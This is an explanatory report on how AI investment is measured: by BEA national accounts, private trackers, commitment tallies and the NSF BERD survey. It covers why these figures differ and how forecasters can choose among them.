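# National statistics on AI investment and their reliability as forecasting inputs

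## What the different AI investment figures count

"AI investment" can mean research spending; the data centers, computers and software that businesses buy; the cash that investors put into AI companies; or the sums that governments and firms have promised for future years. Published totals for the same place and nearly the same year can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten, even when each is calculated correctly.

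No statistical agency yet publishes a regular series that would settle the matter. The US national accounts, the official record of what the economy produces and spends, have no line item for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, point this out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026. In late November BEA still described the release as a plan, now under the heading "super intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 had replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term across the executive branch. Britain is at a similar stage. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out how the Office for National Statistics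 intends to build a separate AI account.

In the meantime, readers depend on three kinds of producer. Statistical agencies such as BEA and ONS compile totals for investment, research and trade that include AI spending along with much else. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich economies, multiplies such totals by an estimated AI share, or AI intensity coefficient, to get a figure for each country. Private trackers, including banks, news organizations and university groups, add up amounts from company filings or funding deals.

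### Five flows of money

Research and development (R&D) spending pays for the staff and computing time used to develop new algorithms and models. Statisticians measure it by surveying companies and universities. The US National Science Foundation has identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019, and its surveys supply most of BEA's data on research investment, according to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*.

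National accounts measure investment as gross fixed capital formation, which is spending within one country on assets that producers will use for more than a year. It includes buildings, servers and software, as well as R&D under the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard. The 2025 edition, which agencies are now introducing, addresses AI explicitly. Land is excluded because nobody produced it. Electricity counts as intermediate consumption instead, because businesses use it up in production.

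Capital expenditure, or capex, is the spending on long-lived assets that a company reports under accounting rules, including its spending abroad. The best-known series covers the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, and includes land, buildings, servers and networking equipment for any purpose. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, regard the trend as a clear sign of the AI boom but find the level hard to interpret, because it includes spending unrelated to AI and increasingly misses data center space that the companies lease.

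Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts from analysts' forecast that the US hyperscalers would spend $794 billion on capex in 2026. It subtracts what those companies were already spending in 2022, adds private companies and firms outside the US, removes leases that other companies report as hardware purchases, and allocates the remainder by location. The result is about $1 trillion for the world and $581 billion for the United States. The hyperscaler capex forecast therefore understates world AI investment and overstates US AI investment, each by roughly $200 billion.

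Funding-round totals count what investors pay for shares in a company, which the company may not yet have spent on building or research. Trackers often add mergers and acquisitions, where the cash goes to the previous shareholders and may never reach an AI project. The Stanford AI Index, a university compilation, has a total of this kind for 2025. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, puts it at $581 billion and lists venture rounds, private equity, mergers and minority stakes, but no capital expenditure. Goldman Sachs' estimate of American AI investment in 2026 happens to be the same figure, so readers could easily mistake one for confirmation of the other.

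Announced multi-year commitments are promises about future spending, ranging from a signed order for servers to a pledge in a minister's speech. Headline totals often mix them with money already spent. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* gives this as one reason the figures are so noisy, along with differences in scope, since some figures cover only R&D and others include military AI. The OECD's own definition is broad enough that spending on skills makes up about two-fifths of its €257 billion estimate for the European Union in 2023.

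### The accounting vocabulary

A business can *expense* a payment, charging all of it to the current year's costs, or *capitalize* it, recording an asset and spreading the cost over the years of use. National accountants have their own rules for what to capitalize, which Highfill and colleagues illustrate with simple cases. If a telecommunications company pays $100 for custom AI customer-service software, the accounts record $100 of investment. They also record $100 if the company's own staff do the work, with $50 of research and $50 of programming, because statisticians value this own-account production at cost. But when a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, the $25 is intermediate consumption and adds nothing to investment.

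Much of the work firms put into AI is recorded as a running cost rather than an investment. Building prompt libraries, curating data and retraining staff all create something of lasting use, and Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that expensing them makes the measured stock of AI capital too small.

Investment figures also differ in whether they measure a *flow* or a *stock*. Capex and gross fixed capital formation are flows, or amounts per period. The stock is what is still in use at a given moment, after scrapping and wear. Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion for 2026 is a flow. Its $1.8 trillion for all AI investment since 2022 is a running total of flows, which overstates the stock to the extent that companies have already retired some of the older servers. Flows can also cover different periods. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*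 cites both an estimated $420 billion of AI infrastructure spending by major US technology companies in 2025 and one investment manager's projection of $7.5 trillion. The projection covers the whole world over five years, or about $1.5 trillion a year.

Agencies also often publish quarterly figures at an annual rate, which is roughly the quarter's amount times four. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* uses such a rate when it puts US investment in data centers, computers and software above $1 trillion. That total comes from official US data and includes ordinary office computers and all business software, so it isn't comparable to Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion figure for the world.

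Figures in current money differ from figures for quantities, which statisticians calculate by dividing spending by a price index, or deflator. If spending doubles while the price of a unit of computing halves, the quantity has quadrupled. The gap can be very wide in AI. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimated that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. The same brief, also circulated by the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) as *AI在GDP统计中的位置在哪里?* (2026), reported that spending on AI computing rose by more than 140 percent a year and raw computing capacity by more than 200 percent. At those minimum rates, spending multiplied by 2.4 each year and capacity by 3, so a dollar bought about a quarter more capacity every year. Better algorithms account for most of the remaining difference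 between capacity growth and the 2,000 percent estimate, which depends heavily on the method of adjusting for quality.

Last, official estimates change after publication. BEA revises each quarter's GDP as fuller data arrive. It first estimated real growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0 percent a year. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered that to 1.6 percent, with a third estimate due a month later. A forecast that draws on such a series should state which published version, or vintage, it used, since anyone who checks the series a year later will see different numbers.

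### Following 100 dollars

In a hypothetical example, an investor pays $100 for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends the $100 renting a cloud company's computers to train a model. The cloud company spends the $100 on a server assembled in Mexico.

| What happens | Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The investor buys shares | Funding databases, as money raised | $100 |
| The developer rents computers to train a model | Research surveys, as R&D spending | $100 |
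| The same rental | National accounts, as investment in R&D | $100 |
| The cloud company buys a server | The company's filings, as capex | $100 |
| The same purchase | National accounts, as investment in equipment | $100 |
| The server crosses the border | Trade statistics, as an import | $100 |

Adding the funding total, the survey figure, the capex and the investment in the national accounts gives a total of $500 for the investor's $100, not including the imported server.

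Renting a computer is usually a running cost, but it can count as investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy (2026), gives the example of a developer that trains a new model on another company's cloud. The rental is part of the cost of research, and research counts as an asset. This holds only if the developer books the payment as R&D. If it had rented the same machines to answer customers' questions, the $100 rental would have been intermediate consumption.

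The two investment entries are correct in the national accounts because a trained model and a server are separate assets. GDP does not double either, because $100 of research plus $100 of equipment, less $100 of imports, is $100. But it is a mistake to read the $200 as the amount of money that went into AI or hardware, since only $100 was spent on equipment.

In practice, the cloud company normally buys the server before it collects the rent, and the two sums differ. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, while cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million to rent such a rack for a year, so research spending and capex can differ widely even for the same machine. The investor and the cloud company may also be the same firm. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon has invested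 in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Some of the money in a funding round then returns to the investor as cloud revenue and can pay for more servers.

### Announced and actual spending

The Wall Street Journal examined the footnotes of nine technology companies' filings and found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, most of it related to AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese report on the analysis. That is about five times the roughly $600 billion of capex in the preceding year.

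Accounting rules keep many commitments off the balance sheet. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for equipment that the supplier has not yet delivered. It reaches the balance sheet only on delivery. Leases work in a similar way. Meta has agreed to rent Hyperion, a giant data center in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20. It counts $12.3 billion for the initial lease. It has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early, but it thinks a payout is unlikely and records no liability for it. A forecaster could defensibly enter Hyperion as a four-year project or a 20-year one.

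The main information missing from a commitment total is the period each commitment covers. Bloomberg's October 2026 tally, summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026), combines $1.3 trillion of future leases, some lasting 30 years, with $1.9 trillion of other orders, many of them short-term. A hypothetical $300 billion lease spread over 30 years would, once begun, take about as much from next year's budget as a $10 billion order due that year, but it would count thirty times as much in the total.

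The tallies are also hard to compare with one another. Bloomberg's July count covered four companies and came to $2.4 trillion. The October count added Oracle, which accounts for part of the apparent growth. The Journal's count of nine companies included Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips to the others on the list, so the same chip can appear in a customer's order and again in the chip company's orders to its suppliers. Companies also differ in what they report, and some commitments, such as Amazon's content deals, are unrelated to data centers. Adding commitments to a capex forecast would count the same servers twice, because a commitment becomes capex when the servers arrive.

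### Choosing a figure

Forecasters of AI progress want these numbers because spending buys computing power, which is one driver of what AI systems can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build, buy or lease data center capacity and use it to run experiments, train new models and run finished ones. Developers seldom publish how much capacity they have, but their suppliers and landlords file accounts every quarter, so spending serves as a proxy. The proxy is incomplete because hardware budgets don't reflect better algorithms, which make models about three times as efficient each year, according to an estimate the paper cites.

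Which investment figure is useful depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of how much computing power developers will have in 2028 needs worldwide capex and the commitments that fall due before then, with leases counted once and the money converted into quantities. National investment totals are a poor fit for this purpose because a model can train on servers in any country. A forecast of American GDP growth needs investment inside the United States, minus imports. A forecast of whether an unprofitable developer can pay its cloud bills next year needs data on funding rounds, which are best left out of the other two forecasts.

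## Finding AI spending in the national accounts

Most AI spending is already in the US national accounts, but it is not labeled as AI. The accounts classify purchases by type of product and type of buyer, not by whether they were for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has no AI heading because it does not treat AI as a kind of asset. Highfill and colleagues explain that developing AI creates other kinds of assets, chiefly research, software and the machinery that makes chips. BEA's supply and use tables, which trace each product from its makers to its buyers, have thousands of categories. These are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered woodworking saw blade, but none contains only AI products.

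### Four kinds of AI purchase

Under the 2008 SNA, an item that a business buys counts as investment if the business will use it for more than a year, and as intermediate consumption otherwise. An item that a business builds into something for sale is intermediate consumption, however long it lasts. Anything a household buys, other than a home, is household consumption.

| Transaction | Treatment under the 2008 SNA | Where it appears in the US accounts |
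|---|---|---|
| A server maker buys a chip | Intermediate consumption | Inside the price of the server |
| A data center operator buys a server | Investment | Computers and peripheral equipment |
| A developer trains a model for its own use | Investment, as own-account production | Research and development, or software |
| A firm takes out a short AI subscription | Intermediate consumption | Inside the price of what the firm sells |
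| A household takes out an AI subscription | Household consumption | Consumer spending |

Suppose a server maker pays $70 for a chip and sells the finished server for $100. GDP counts the server at $100, which already includes the chip, so adding chip sales to server sales would count the chip twice and give $170. Chips that the server maker has bought but not used by the end of a quarter add to its inventories, and that addition counts toward GDP but not toward gross fixed capital formation. Spending on chip research and chipmaking machines also counts as investment by the companies that pay for it.

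National accounts record servers as investment regardless of what they run, so a machine that trains language models appears in the same line as one that processes payrolls. The accounts attribute the investment to the company that owns the server, not to customers who rent time on it.

A model trained in-house has no sale price, so statisticians add up what it cost. If a developer spends $30 million on researchers' pay and $60 million on rented computers, and its own machines lose $10 million of value during the work, the accounts record a $100 million asset. The telecommunications company in the example by Highfill and colleagues divided its work neatly between research and programming, but a real developer would struggle to do the same because the same engineers often do both. The split affects the published figures because research spending appears in none of the three series that analysts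 commonly use as stand-ins for AI.

Under the one-year rule, an AI model that its developer retires after eight months would not qualify as an asset if judged alone. In practice, statisticians capitalize the research spending that companies report in surveys rather than checking each model. They do this because they consider the knowledge to carry over into later work.

GDP includes a firm's AI subscription, but only as part of the price of what the firm sells. In the third example by Highfill and colleagues, a software firm uses the $25 code generator to produce custom software, which it sells for $100. The firm contributes $75 of value added and the AI provider $25. Highfill and colleagues warn against concluding that the software contains $25 worth of AI, because any time the tool saved shows up in the software firm's own surplus, where nobody can separate it from everything else. A software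 license that lasts several years can count as investment, but firms typically pay for AI services by the month or by use.

The same subscription adds directly to household consumption if a family pays for it, but counts as a business input if a self-employed designer buys it for work. Free use of a chatbot adds nothing to consumption, since no one pays. If employers started paying for chatbots that employees had been buying themselves, that spending would therefore move out of household consumption even if no one used AI differently.

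### Three stand-in series

Analysts who need a quarterly figure for American AI investment usually use one or more of three BEA investment series: computers and peripheral equipment, software, and data center construction. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes BEA's levels for computers in FRED's *Private fixed investment* tables, and FRED has a matching table for software. BEA bases its data center series on the Census Bureau's construction spending survey, which is also the source of the older figure below.

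| Series | Annual rate | Spending unrelated to AI that it contains | AI spending that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | $326 billion (fourth quarter of 2025) | Office PCs, printers, storage, ordinary servers | Networking, power and cooling equipment |
| Software | $782 billion (fourth quarter of 2025) | Accounting, payroll, design and other business software | AI subscriptions, and model development booked as research |
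| Data center construction | About $40 billion (June 2025) | Buildings for websites, email, storage and corporate systems | The machines inside the buildings |

Investment in computers and software together came to about $1.1 trillion. Software, most of it unrelated to AI, made up 71 percent of that, so the total is a poor measure of the level of AI investment. Between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, computer investment rose by 75 percent and software investment by 10 percent, so computers accounted for two-thirds of the combined increase of $211 billion. Growth in computer investment alone is therefore a fairly good sign of the hardware boom.

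AI investment could also exceed the sum of the three series, because they leave out research, which accounts for much of the cost of developing models, and the equipment that connects, powers and cools the servers. The series overstate AI investment in some places and understate it in others, and these errors may not cancel out.

BEA (2025) introduced the data center line in September 2025 by splitting investment in office buildings into data centers and all other offices. The bureau has no price index for data centers, so it adjusts the line for inflation with a mix of price indexes for industrial buildings and warehouses. The line covers only the structures, which cost less than the chips and other equipment inside them. Its name can mislead because "data center investment" often includes that equipment, as it does in Carollo and colleagues' usage.

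News coverage often relabels these series. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software by 9.6 percent. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, called the same 37.4 percent a rise in "AI equipment spending." That figure includes all the laptops American businesses bought that quarter. It is also an annual rate, so the rise over the three months was about 8 percent.

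Analysts also differ in which series they use. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), counts computers and software as AI-related capital spending and leaves out data center construction. His figures, published in late November, replaced those from the month before. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had raised growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because it revised investment upward, and Chinn found that the AI-related part of investment had gone up as well.

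BEA also revises older quarters. According to its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the September 30, 2026 update made every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 open to revision. The levels for computers and software above come from tables dated February and March 2026, before that update. Those tables are still the right ones for checking a forecast made in the spring of 2026.

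### Measuring the excess over an old trend

One way to remove ordinary spending from a stand-in series is to estimate what spending would have been without the AI boom. The analyst fits a trend to the years before 2023, extends it to the present and counts everything above it as AI investment. Brandsaas and others (2025) used this approach, which needs no new data and gives an estimate in dollars.

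The annual figures for computers show how to measure spending above trend. In the February 2026 vintage of FRED, investment in computers was $147 billion in 2021, $160 billion in 2022, $149 billion in 2023, $179 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025. It grew by 8.9 percent from 2021 to 2022. At that rate it would have reached $207 billion in 2025, so the excess is $64 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the baseline, and two years are too few to set a reliable one.

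| Baseline, using only data from before 2023 | Ordinary spending assumed in 2025 | Excess in 2024 | Excess in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing at 8.9 percent a year | $207 billion | −$11 billion | $64 billion |
| Spending stays at its 2022 level | $160 billion | $18 billion | $111 billion |
| Spending stays at its 2021–2022 average | $154 billion | $25 billion | $117 billion |

The estimates for 2025 differ by almost a factor of two. Under some of the estimates for 2024, there was no AI investment, although companies were buying AI servers that year. Growth rates are even less reliable. The excess over the baseline rose sixfold in a year if the baseline is 2022 spending, and less than fivefold if it is the two-year average. With the rising baseline, the growth rate is meaningless because the excess started below zero. A forecast that extrapolates the growth of the excess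 will therefore depend mostly on the choice of baseline.

The problem gets worse as the baseline ages, because small errors in the assumed growth rate compound. Suppose that ordinary spending on computers was $160 billion in 2022 and grows by 5 percent a year, but the analyst assumes 8 percent. The analyst would then subtract about $16 billion too much in 2025 and about $60 billion too much in 2030.

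The baseline is meant to show what companies would have spent without AI, but over time it also stops matching their actual non-AI spending, because the boom changes that too. A cloud company might delay replacing its ordinary servers to free up money for AI machines. Ordinary spending would then fall below the trend, and the excess would understate AI investment. Higher prices can have the opposite effect. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips, which ordinary laptops also contain. If laptops cost more as a result, the method counts the increase as AI investment.

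The baseline years also included some AI activity, all of which the method counts as ordinary. The share of US patent applications that involved AI rose from 9 percent in 2002 to nearly 16 percent in 2018, according to Patent Office figures that Highfill and colleagues cite. Patents do not measure spending, but the figures suggest that a good deal of AI work was under way before 2023.

The method suits computers better than software. Computer investment jumped by half between 2024 and 2025, far more than any plausible trend would predict. Software investment has grown more smoothly, and software makers often add AI features to products that customers already buy. When a company renews its accounting software at the usual price and gets an AI assistant with it, spending does not rise above the trend. Even for computers, data revisions can change both the baseline and the recent spending compared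 with it. The September 2026 update, for example, covered 2021 and 2022 as well as recent years.

### What the 2025 SNA changes

The 2025 SNA, which the United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed in March 2025, treats AI as a type of computer software. It recommends that countries show AI as an "of which" item, a part of a total that statisticians also list separately. Listing AI this way does not add to GDP. If a country invested $100 billion in software, of which $15 billion was AI, total software investment would still be $100 billion.

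The new AI item in the national accounts will be much narrower than what most people mean by AI investment, because servers will still count as equipment, data centers as structures, and research as a separate asset. Most of the recent boom has been in hardware, so the AI item will probably be far smaller than the capital spending of the large cloud companies, even if both figures are accurate. Anyone who reads it as a country's total AI investment could wrongly conclude that earlier estimates were greatly exaggerated.

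Statisticians will also have to decide which software counts as AI. Government definitions vary in breadth, and Highfill and colleagues compare several. The Census Bureau's definition includes predictive analytics and decision-making systems, which businesses were using long before chatbots. Even with an agreed definition, it is unclear how to treat an ordinary product with an AI feature. Counting its whole price would eventually classify most software as AI, while counting only the feature requires a separate price, which sellers seldom set.

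The 2025 SNA also counts data as investment if the owner will use it in production for more than a year. The 2008 edition counts databases as assets, but when a company builds its own, the recorded value leaves out the cost of obtaining the data in it. Recording customer behavior or labeling images for a training set can therefore become investment under the new edition, where before it was mostly a running cost.

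*Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA article, gives experimental estimates of the data and databases that American organizations produced for their own use between 1997 and 2024. The estimates cover investment, prices, depreciation and remaining stock by industry. Including these assets raises average annual economic growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points, which adds up to about 1.5 percent more GDP over the period. This modest effect covers all data, of which AI training data is only one part.

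The change could still distort a forecast. When an agency adopts the new rules, measured investment will rise even if actual spending does not. Agencies normally revise earlier years to match, but a forecaster who joins an old series to a new one could mistake the resulting jump for a surge in investment. The cost of preparing training data may also move from software to data, which would change the AI item even if total spending stayed the same.

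### Why cost and value differ

The 2025 edition still values own-account assets at the sum of their costs. These costs are the pay of the staff who did the work, the goods and services they used up, the wear on the equipment and, for a business, a normal return on its capital. For software, agencies usually estimate the pay by counting workers in relevant occupations and assuming what share of their time goes into lasting assets. If the assumed share were 25 percent rather than 50 percent, the pay component would halve.

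Cost is a reasonable guide to value when many firms make similar things, because a firm that regularly spends more than its products are worth will go out of business. It is a poorer guide for AI models. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on a model, and one model attracts millions of customers while the other performs so badly that its developer never releases it. Both enter the accounts at about $100 million, because agencies in practice include the cost of failed research. If a third developer used a better algorithm to match the successful model for $10 million, the accounts would record a tenth as much investment for an equally useful asset.

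Statisticians prefer to value assets at market prices rather than at cost, but AI models rarely have a market price because developers sell access to them instead of selling them outright. A developer's share price doesn't isolate the value of its models, since it also reflects the company's staff, its brand and investors' hopes for future models.

Valuation by cost suits forecasts of the resources going into AI, because the costs cover staff and computing time. It is much less suitable for estimating what AI contributes to productivity or how capable a country's models are. A fall in recorded investment could mean that developers were cutting back, or that they had found a cheaper way to do the same thing.

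### New official statistics

BEA's promised statistics on the American AI economy will come well before the new SNA items, but they will measure something different. Arora describes them as an estimate of how much AI production contributes to economic activity through data center construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. This estimate cannot be a measure of investment because it includes energy, which is a running cost for a data center. The statistics will probably resemble BEA's satellite accounts, each of which combines activity related to one theme from across the economy. In BEA's digital economy account, for example, the digital economy made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022.

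To build such an account, BEA chooses the relevant products, estimates what share of each belongs to the theme and then works out the value added and employment by industry. For AI the shares are the hard part. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, review the available sources and find problems with all of them:

- Trade statistics have dozens of semiconductor categories, but they mix AI chips with others.
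- Private market data on AI hardware and software exists, but BEA would need special funding to buy it.
- Filings by chip companies such as Nvidia are free, but the detail can change from year to year, and they may not separate American production from foreign production.
- Data on jobs and wages identifies data scientists and database architects, many of whom work on things other than AI.

The total will also depend on the account's scope. There is a case for including data center construction, and BEA's director lists it first among the activities to cover. An AI satellite account can also overlap with others. AI software already belongs to the digital economy, so adding the AI and digital economy accounts together would count it twice.

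The more direct solution is to ask firms, which government surveys have done occasionally. In a 2019 National Science Foundation survey, 2,590 companies reported spending money on AI research. In another survey that year, about 0.5 percent of firms reported selling AI technologies between 2016 and 2018. Highfill and colleagues suggest adding such questions to existing surveys, since agencies have not asked them consistently. But questions about AI research and sales would not measure what a company spends on AI servers or subscriptions. A question about that spending would have to separate purchases from rentals, and many companies may not know how much of their cloud bill is for AI.

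Official statistics are slow to absorb new survey data. The Census Bureau has merged seven annual business surveys into one, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, and began releasing results for 2023 in the summer of 2025. The detail BEA needed arrived too late for its 2025 update. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled the 2023 results for September 2026, and only for series where the switch between surveys had not disrupted the data. Later rounds of the survey are likely to be faster than the first, but if the same delay applied to a question about AI spending in 2027, the answers would reach the accounts in 2030.

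The international timetable leads to about the same date, as countries aim to adopt the 2025 SNA in 2029 or 2030, after changing their surveys, rebuilding their past figures and, in the European Union, amending the law that governs national accounts. Until countries publish AI items with the same definition, international comparisons will have to rely on estimates such as the OECD's. Some countries may be late, and those with little AI development may not publish the item at all.

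## Using surveys of AI research and development

Companies with ten or more employees carried out $64.8 billion of AI research and development (R&D) in the United States in 2023, up from $37.0 billion in 2022, according to the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey. The Census Bureau runs the survey for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. Unlike the national accounts, BERD provides an official annual dollar figure for AI. That figure covers only R&D, and companies decide for themselves which of their R&D counts as AI.

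### Who answers, and what counts as AI

For the 2023 survey, the Census Bureau selected 46,000 companies from a population of 1.16 million. About 21,000 had a record of doing research and 25,000 did not. The sample always includes the companies with the largest research budgets or payrolls. Smaller companies have a chance of selection as low as 1 in 250, and the bureau weights each answer to represent the companies it did not select. Response is mandatory, but 29 percent of the selected companies sent nothing usable.

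This design suits established companies better than young AI developers. The bureau drew the 2023 sample from its 2022 business register, so a developer founded in 2023 could not be in it. If a company has no research record, its chance of selection depends on its payroll, which is a poor guide to the spending of a laboratory with 50 staff and a very large computing bill.

The form goes to one coordinator in each company, who passes the sections to different specialists. Accountants supply the research costs, while the AI question is in a section meant for research managers. The form defines AI as the branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent." Its examples include speech recognition, biometrics, deep learning, recommender systems and sales forecasting. A retailer that improves its demand forecasts can therefore report AI research, as can a developer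 of language models.

Companies can also report the same research under more than one technology. The AI figure therefore overlaps with the software figure, and the two cannot be added. The software figure was $286 billion in 2023 for research that companies funded themselves. NCSES publishes no AI share for the $137 billion of research that American companies paid for and performed in other countries that year.

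The Annual Business Survey, which NCSES also sponsors with the Census Bureau, covers businesses with as few as one employee. The latest round sampled 330,000 of about 5.6 million, according to NCSES. On AI research, it counts companies instead of dollars. For 2021 it found 50,367 companies that performed or funded AI research, about 1 percent of all employers, as NCSES's *Companies performing or funding artificial intelligence technology R&D, by company size* reports. (A separate question asks whether businesses use AI.)

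The two surveys give very different company counts. Subtracting businesses with fewer than ten employees from the Annual Business Survey total leaves 15,454 companies, but BERD's count for the same year is only 3,790. Part of the gap arises because BERD's count leaves out companies that only pay others to do AI research, as well as those with less than $50,000 of research of any kind. NCSES also warns that it designed BERD to estimate money and that meaningful company counts are difficult to get from it. Average spending per company should be calculated with both numbers from BERD, which gives $7.6 million for 2021. Dividing BERD's dollars by the Annual Business Survey's count would give $1.9 million.

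BERD excludes companies with fewer than ten employees, but this has little effect on its AI total. NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026) puts all research by these smaller companies in selected industries at $5.9 billion in 2023. Even if all of it had gone to AI, the AI total would have been only 9 percent higher.

### What the AI figures show

| Year | AI research by companies with ten or more employees | Share of all business research | Increase from the year before |
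|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20.6 billion | 3.8% | |
| 2021 | $28.9 billion | 4.8% | 40% |
| 2022 | $37.0 billion | 5.4% | 28% |
| 2023 | $64.8 billion | 9.0% | 75% |

The 2023 total is the sum of $62.4 billion of R&D that companies funded themselves and $2.4 billion that others paid them to do, listed on separate lines in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*.

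AI research is concentrated in large companies. According to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, companies with 250 or more employees performed 89 percent of it in 2021, though they made up only 12 percent of the companies with ten or more employees that were active in AI research. Companies with 10 to 49 employees made up 66 percent of these companies and performed 4 percent of the research. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* shows that in 2022, about 40 companies with at least 25,000 employees accounted for 48 percent of AI research spending. Adding about 50 companies with 10,000 to 24,999 employees brings the share to two-thirds.

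Because a few companies account for so much of the total, a handful of missing answers can change it substantially. NCSES notes that, for every total in the table, more than half of the estimate comes from imputation and reweighting, its methods for filling in missing answers. If a company leaves a question blank, statisticians may look for the amount in its public filings. Otherwise they estimate it from the company's earlier answers or from the ratios that similar companies report. An estimate based on last year's AI share would miss part of a boom, while one based on similar companies would be too high if those that answered were unusually active in AI.

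The relative standard error that NCSES publishes for total business research in 2023, 0.27 percent, does not reflect this problem because it measures only sampling error. It also applies to all business research, and the AI estimate is much weaker. A forecaster who applied it to the $64.8 billion for AI would be far too confident.

The AI figure includes research by companies other than model developers. Of the $37.0 billion in 2022, manufacturers performed $12.3 billion, including $5.1 billion by makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Software publishers performed $3.8 billion. Research by chip companies may well lead to better AI, but a forecast of training budgets should leave it out because it is not money that developers spend on training models.

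The results also arrive late. NCSES issued *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey 2023* (2025) on September 30, 2025, 21 months after the end of the year it covers. The first Annual Business Survey tables for 2023 were not released until August 2026, and none of the 33 concerned AI.

NCSES scheduled BERD's 2024 results for October 29, 2026. *Useful Stats*, published by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy, puts the 2024 total at $765 billion, 6.9 percent more than in 2023. That growth rate implies a 2023 total of about $716 billion, but NCSES originally published $722 billion, so growth should not be calculated from the older figure. NCSES can publish its headline total before the full tables, so a year's total may appear before its AI figure.

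In *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey*, a request for permission to continue the survey, the U.S. Census Bureau proposed to run it for 2024 through 2026 "without change." Keeping the same questions makes those years easier to compare, but any new question about computing costs would start with the 2027 survey at the earliest. At the pace of recent releases, the answers would appear in late 2029.

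### Owned and rented chips

When a company capitalizes equipment that it buys for research, BERD counts only each year's depreciation as research spending. Rent for the same equipment normally counts in full as the company incurs it.

Suppose two laboratories each do the same training run on 100 racks of AI chips for six months. One buys its racks at $4.5 million each, the installed cost that the Bank of Italy economists estimated, and depreciates them evenly over five years. The other rents at $6.6 million per rack per year, the lowest cloud quote the same economists gathered. Each pays its researchers $50 million, and the owner also spends $15 million on power, space and technicians.

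| | Laboratory that owns its chips | Laboratory that rents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | $50 million | $50 million |
| Depreciation for six months | $45 million | None |
| Power, space and technicians | $15 million | Included in the rent |
| Rent for six months | None | $330 million |
| **Research spending reported** | **$110 million** | **$380 million** |
| Capital spending for research, reported separately | $450 million | None |

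The two laboratories did identical work, but the one that rents reports more than three times as much research spending as the one that owns its racks. Large customers probably pay less than the quoted price, but even at half that price the renting laboratory would report $215 million, nearly twice as much as the owner. The owner spent more cash that year, however, because it paid $450 million for its racks.

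The owner would report the full $450 million as research spending over five years if it kept using the racks for research, but only $45 million if it switched them to answering customers' questions after the training run.

Adding capital spending for research to research spending counts the price of a server rack twice, once at purchase and again as depreciation, so the depreciation has to be subtracted first. For all business research in 2023, NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives $26.6 billion of depreciation and $38 billion of capital spending, so replacing the depreciation with the capital spending raises the total by less than 2 percent. The percentage is probably much larger for AI, since computing makes up more of the cost, but NCSES does not publish either amount for AI alone.

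Companies assigned only 4 percent of their domestic capital spending, or $38 billion, to research in 2023. That total covers every field, and pharmaceutical companies were the largest group at $8.2 billion. American businesses invested $149 billion in computers that year. A company that trains models on the same machines that serve its customers has to decide how much of their cost to count as research. If it classifies its data centers as general capacity, they do not appear in its research capital.

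BERD does not report rented computing separately. Companies could plausibly include a cloud bill in any of three published cost categories: leased facilities and equipment ($11.0 billion of company-funded research costs in 2023), other purchased services ($20.4 billion) and all other costs ($77.9 billion). These categories also cover all research, not just AI, so the survey cannot be used to separate what AI developers spent on computing from what they spent on people.

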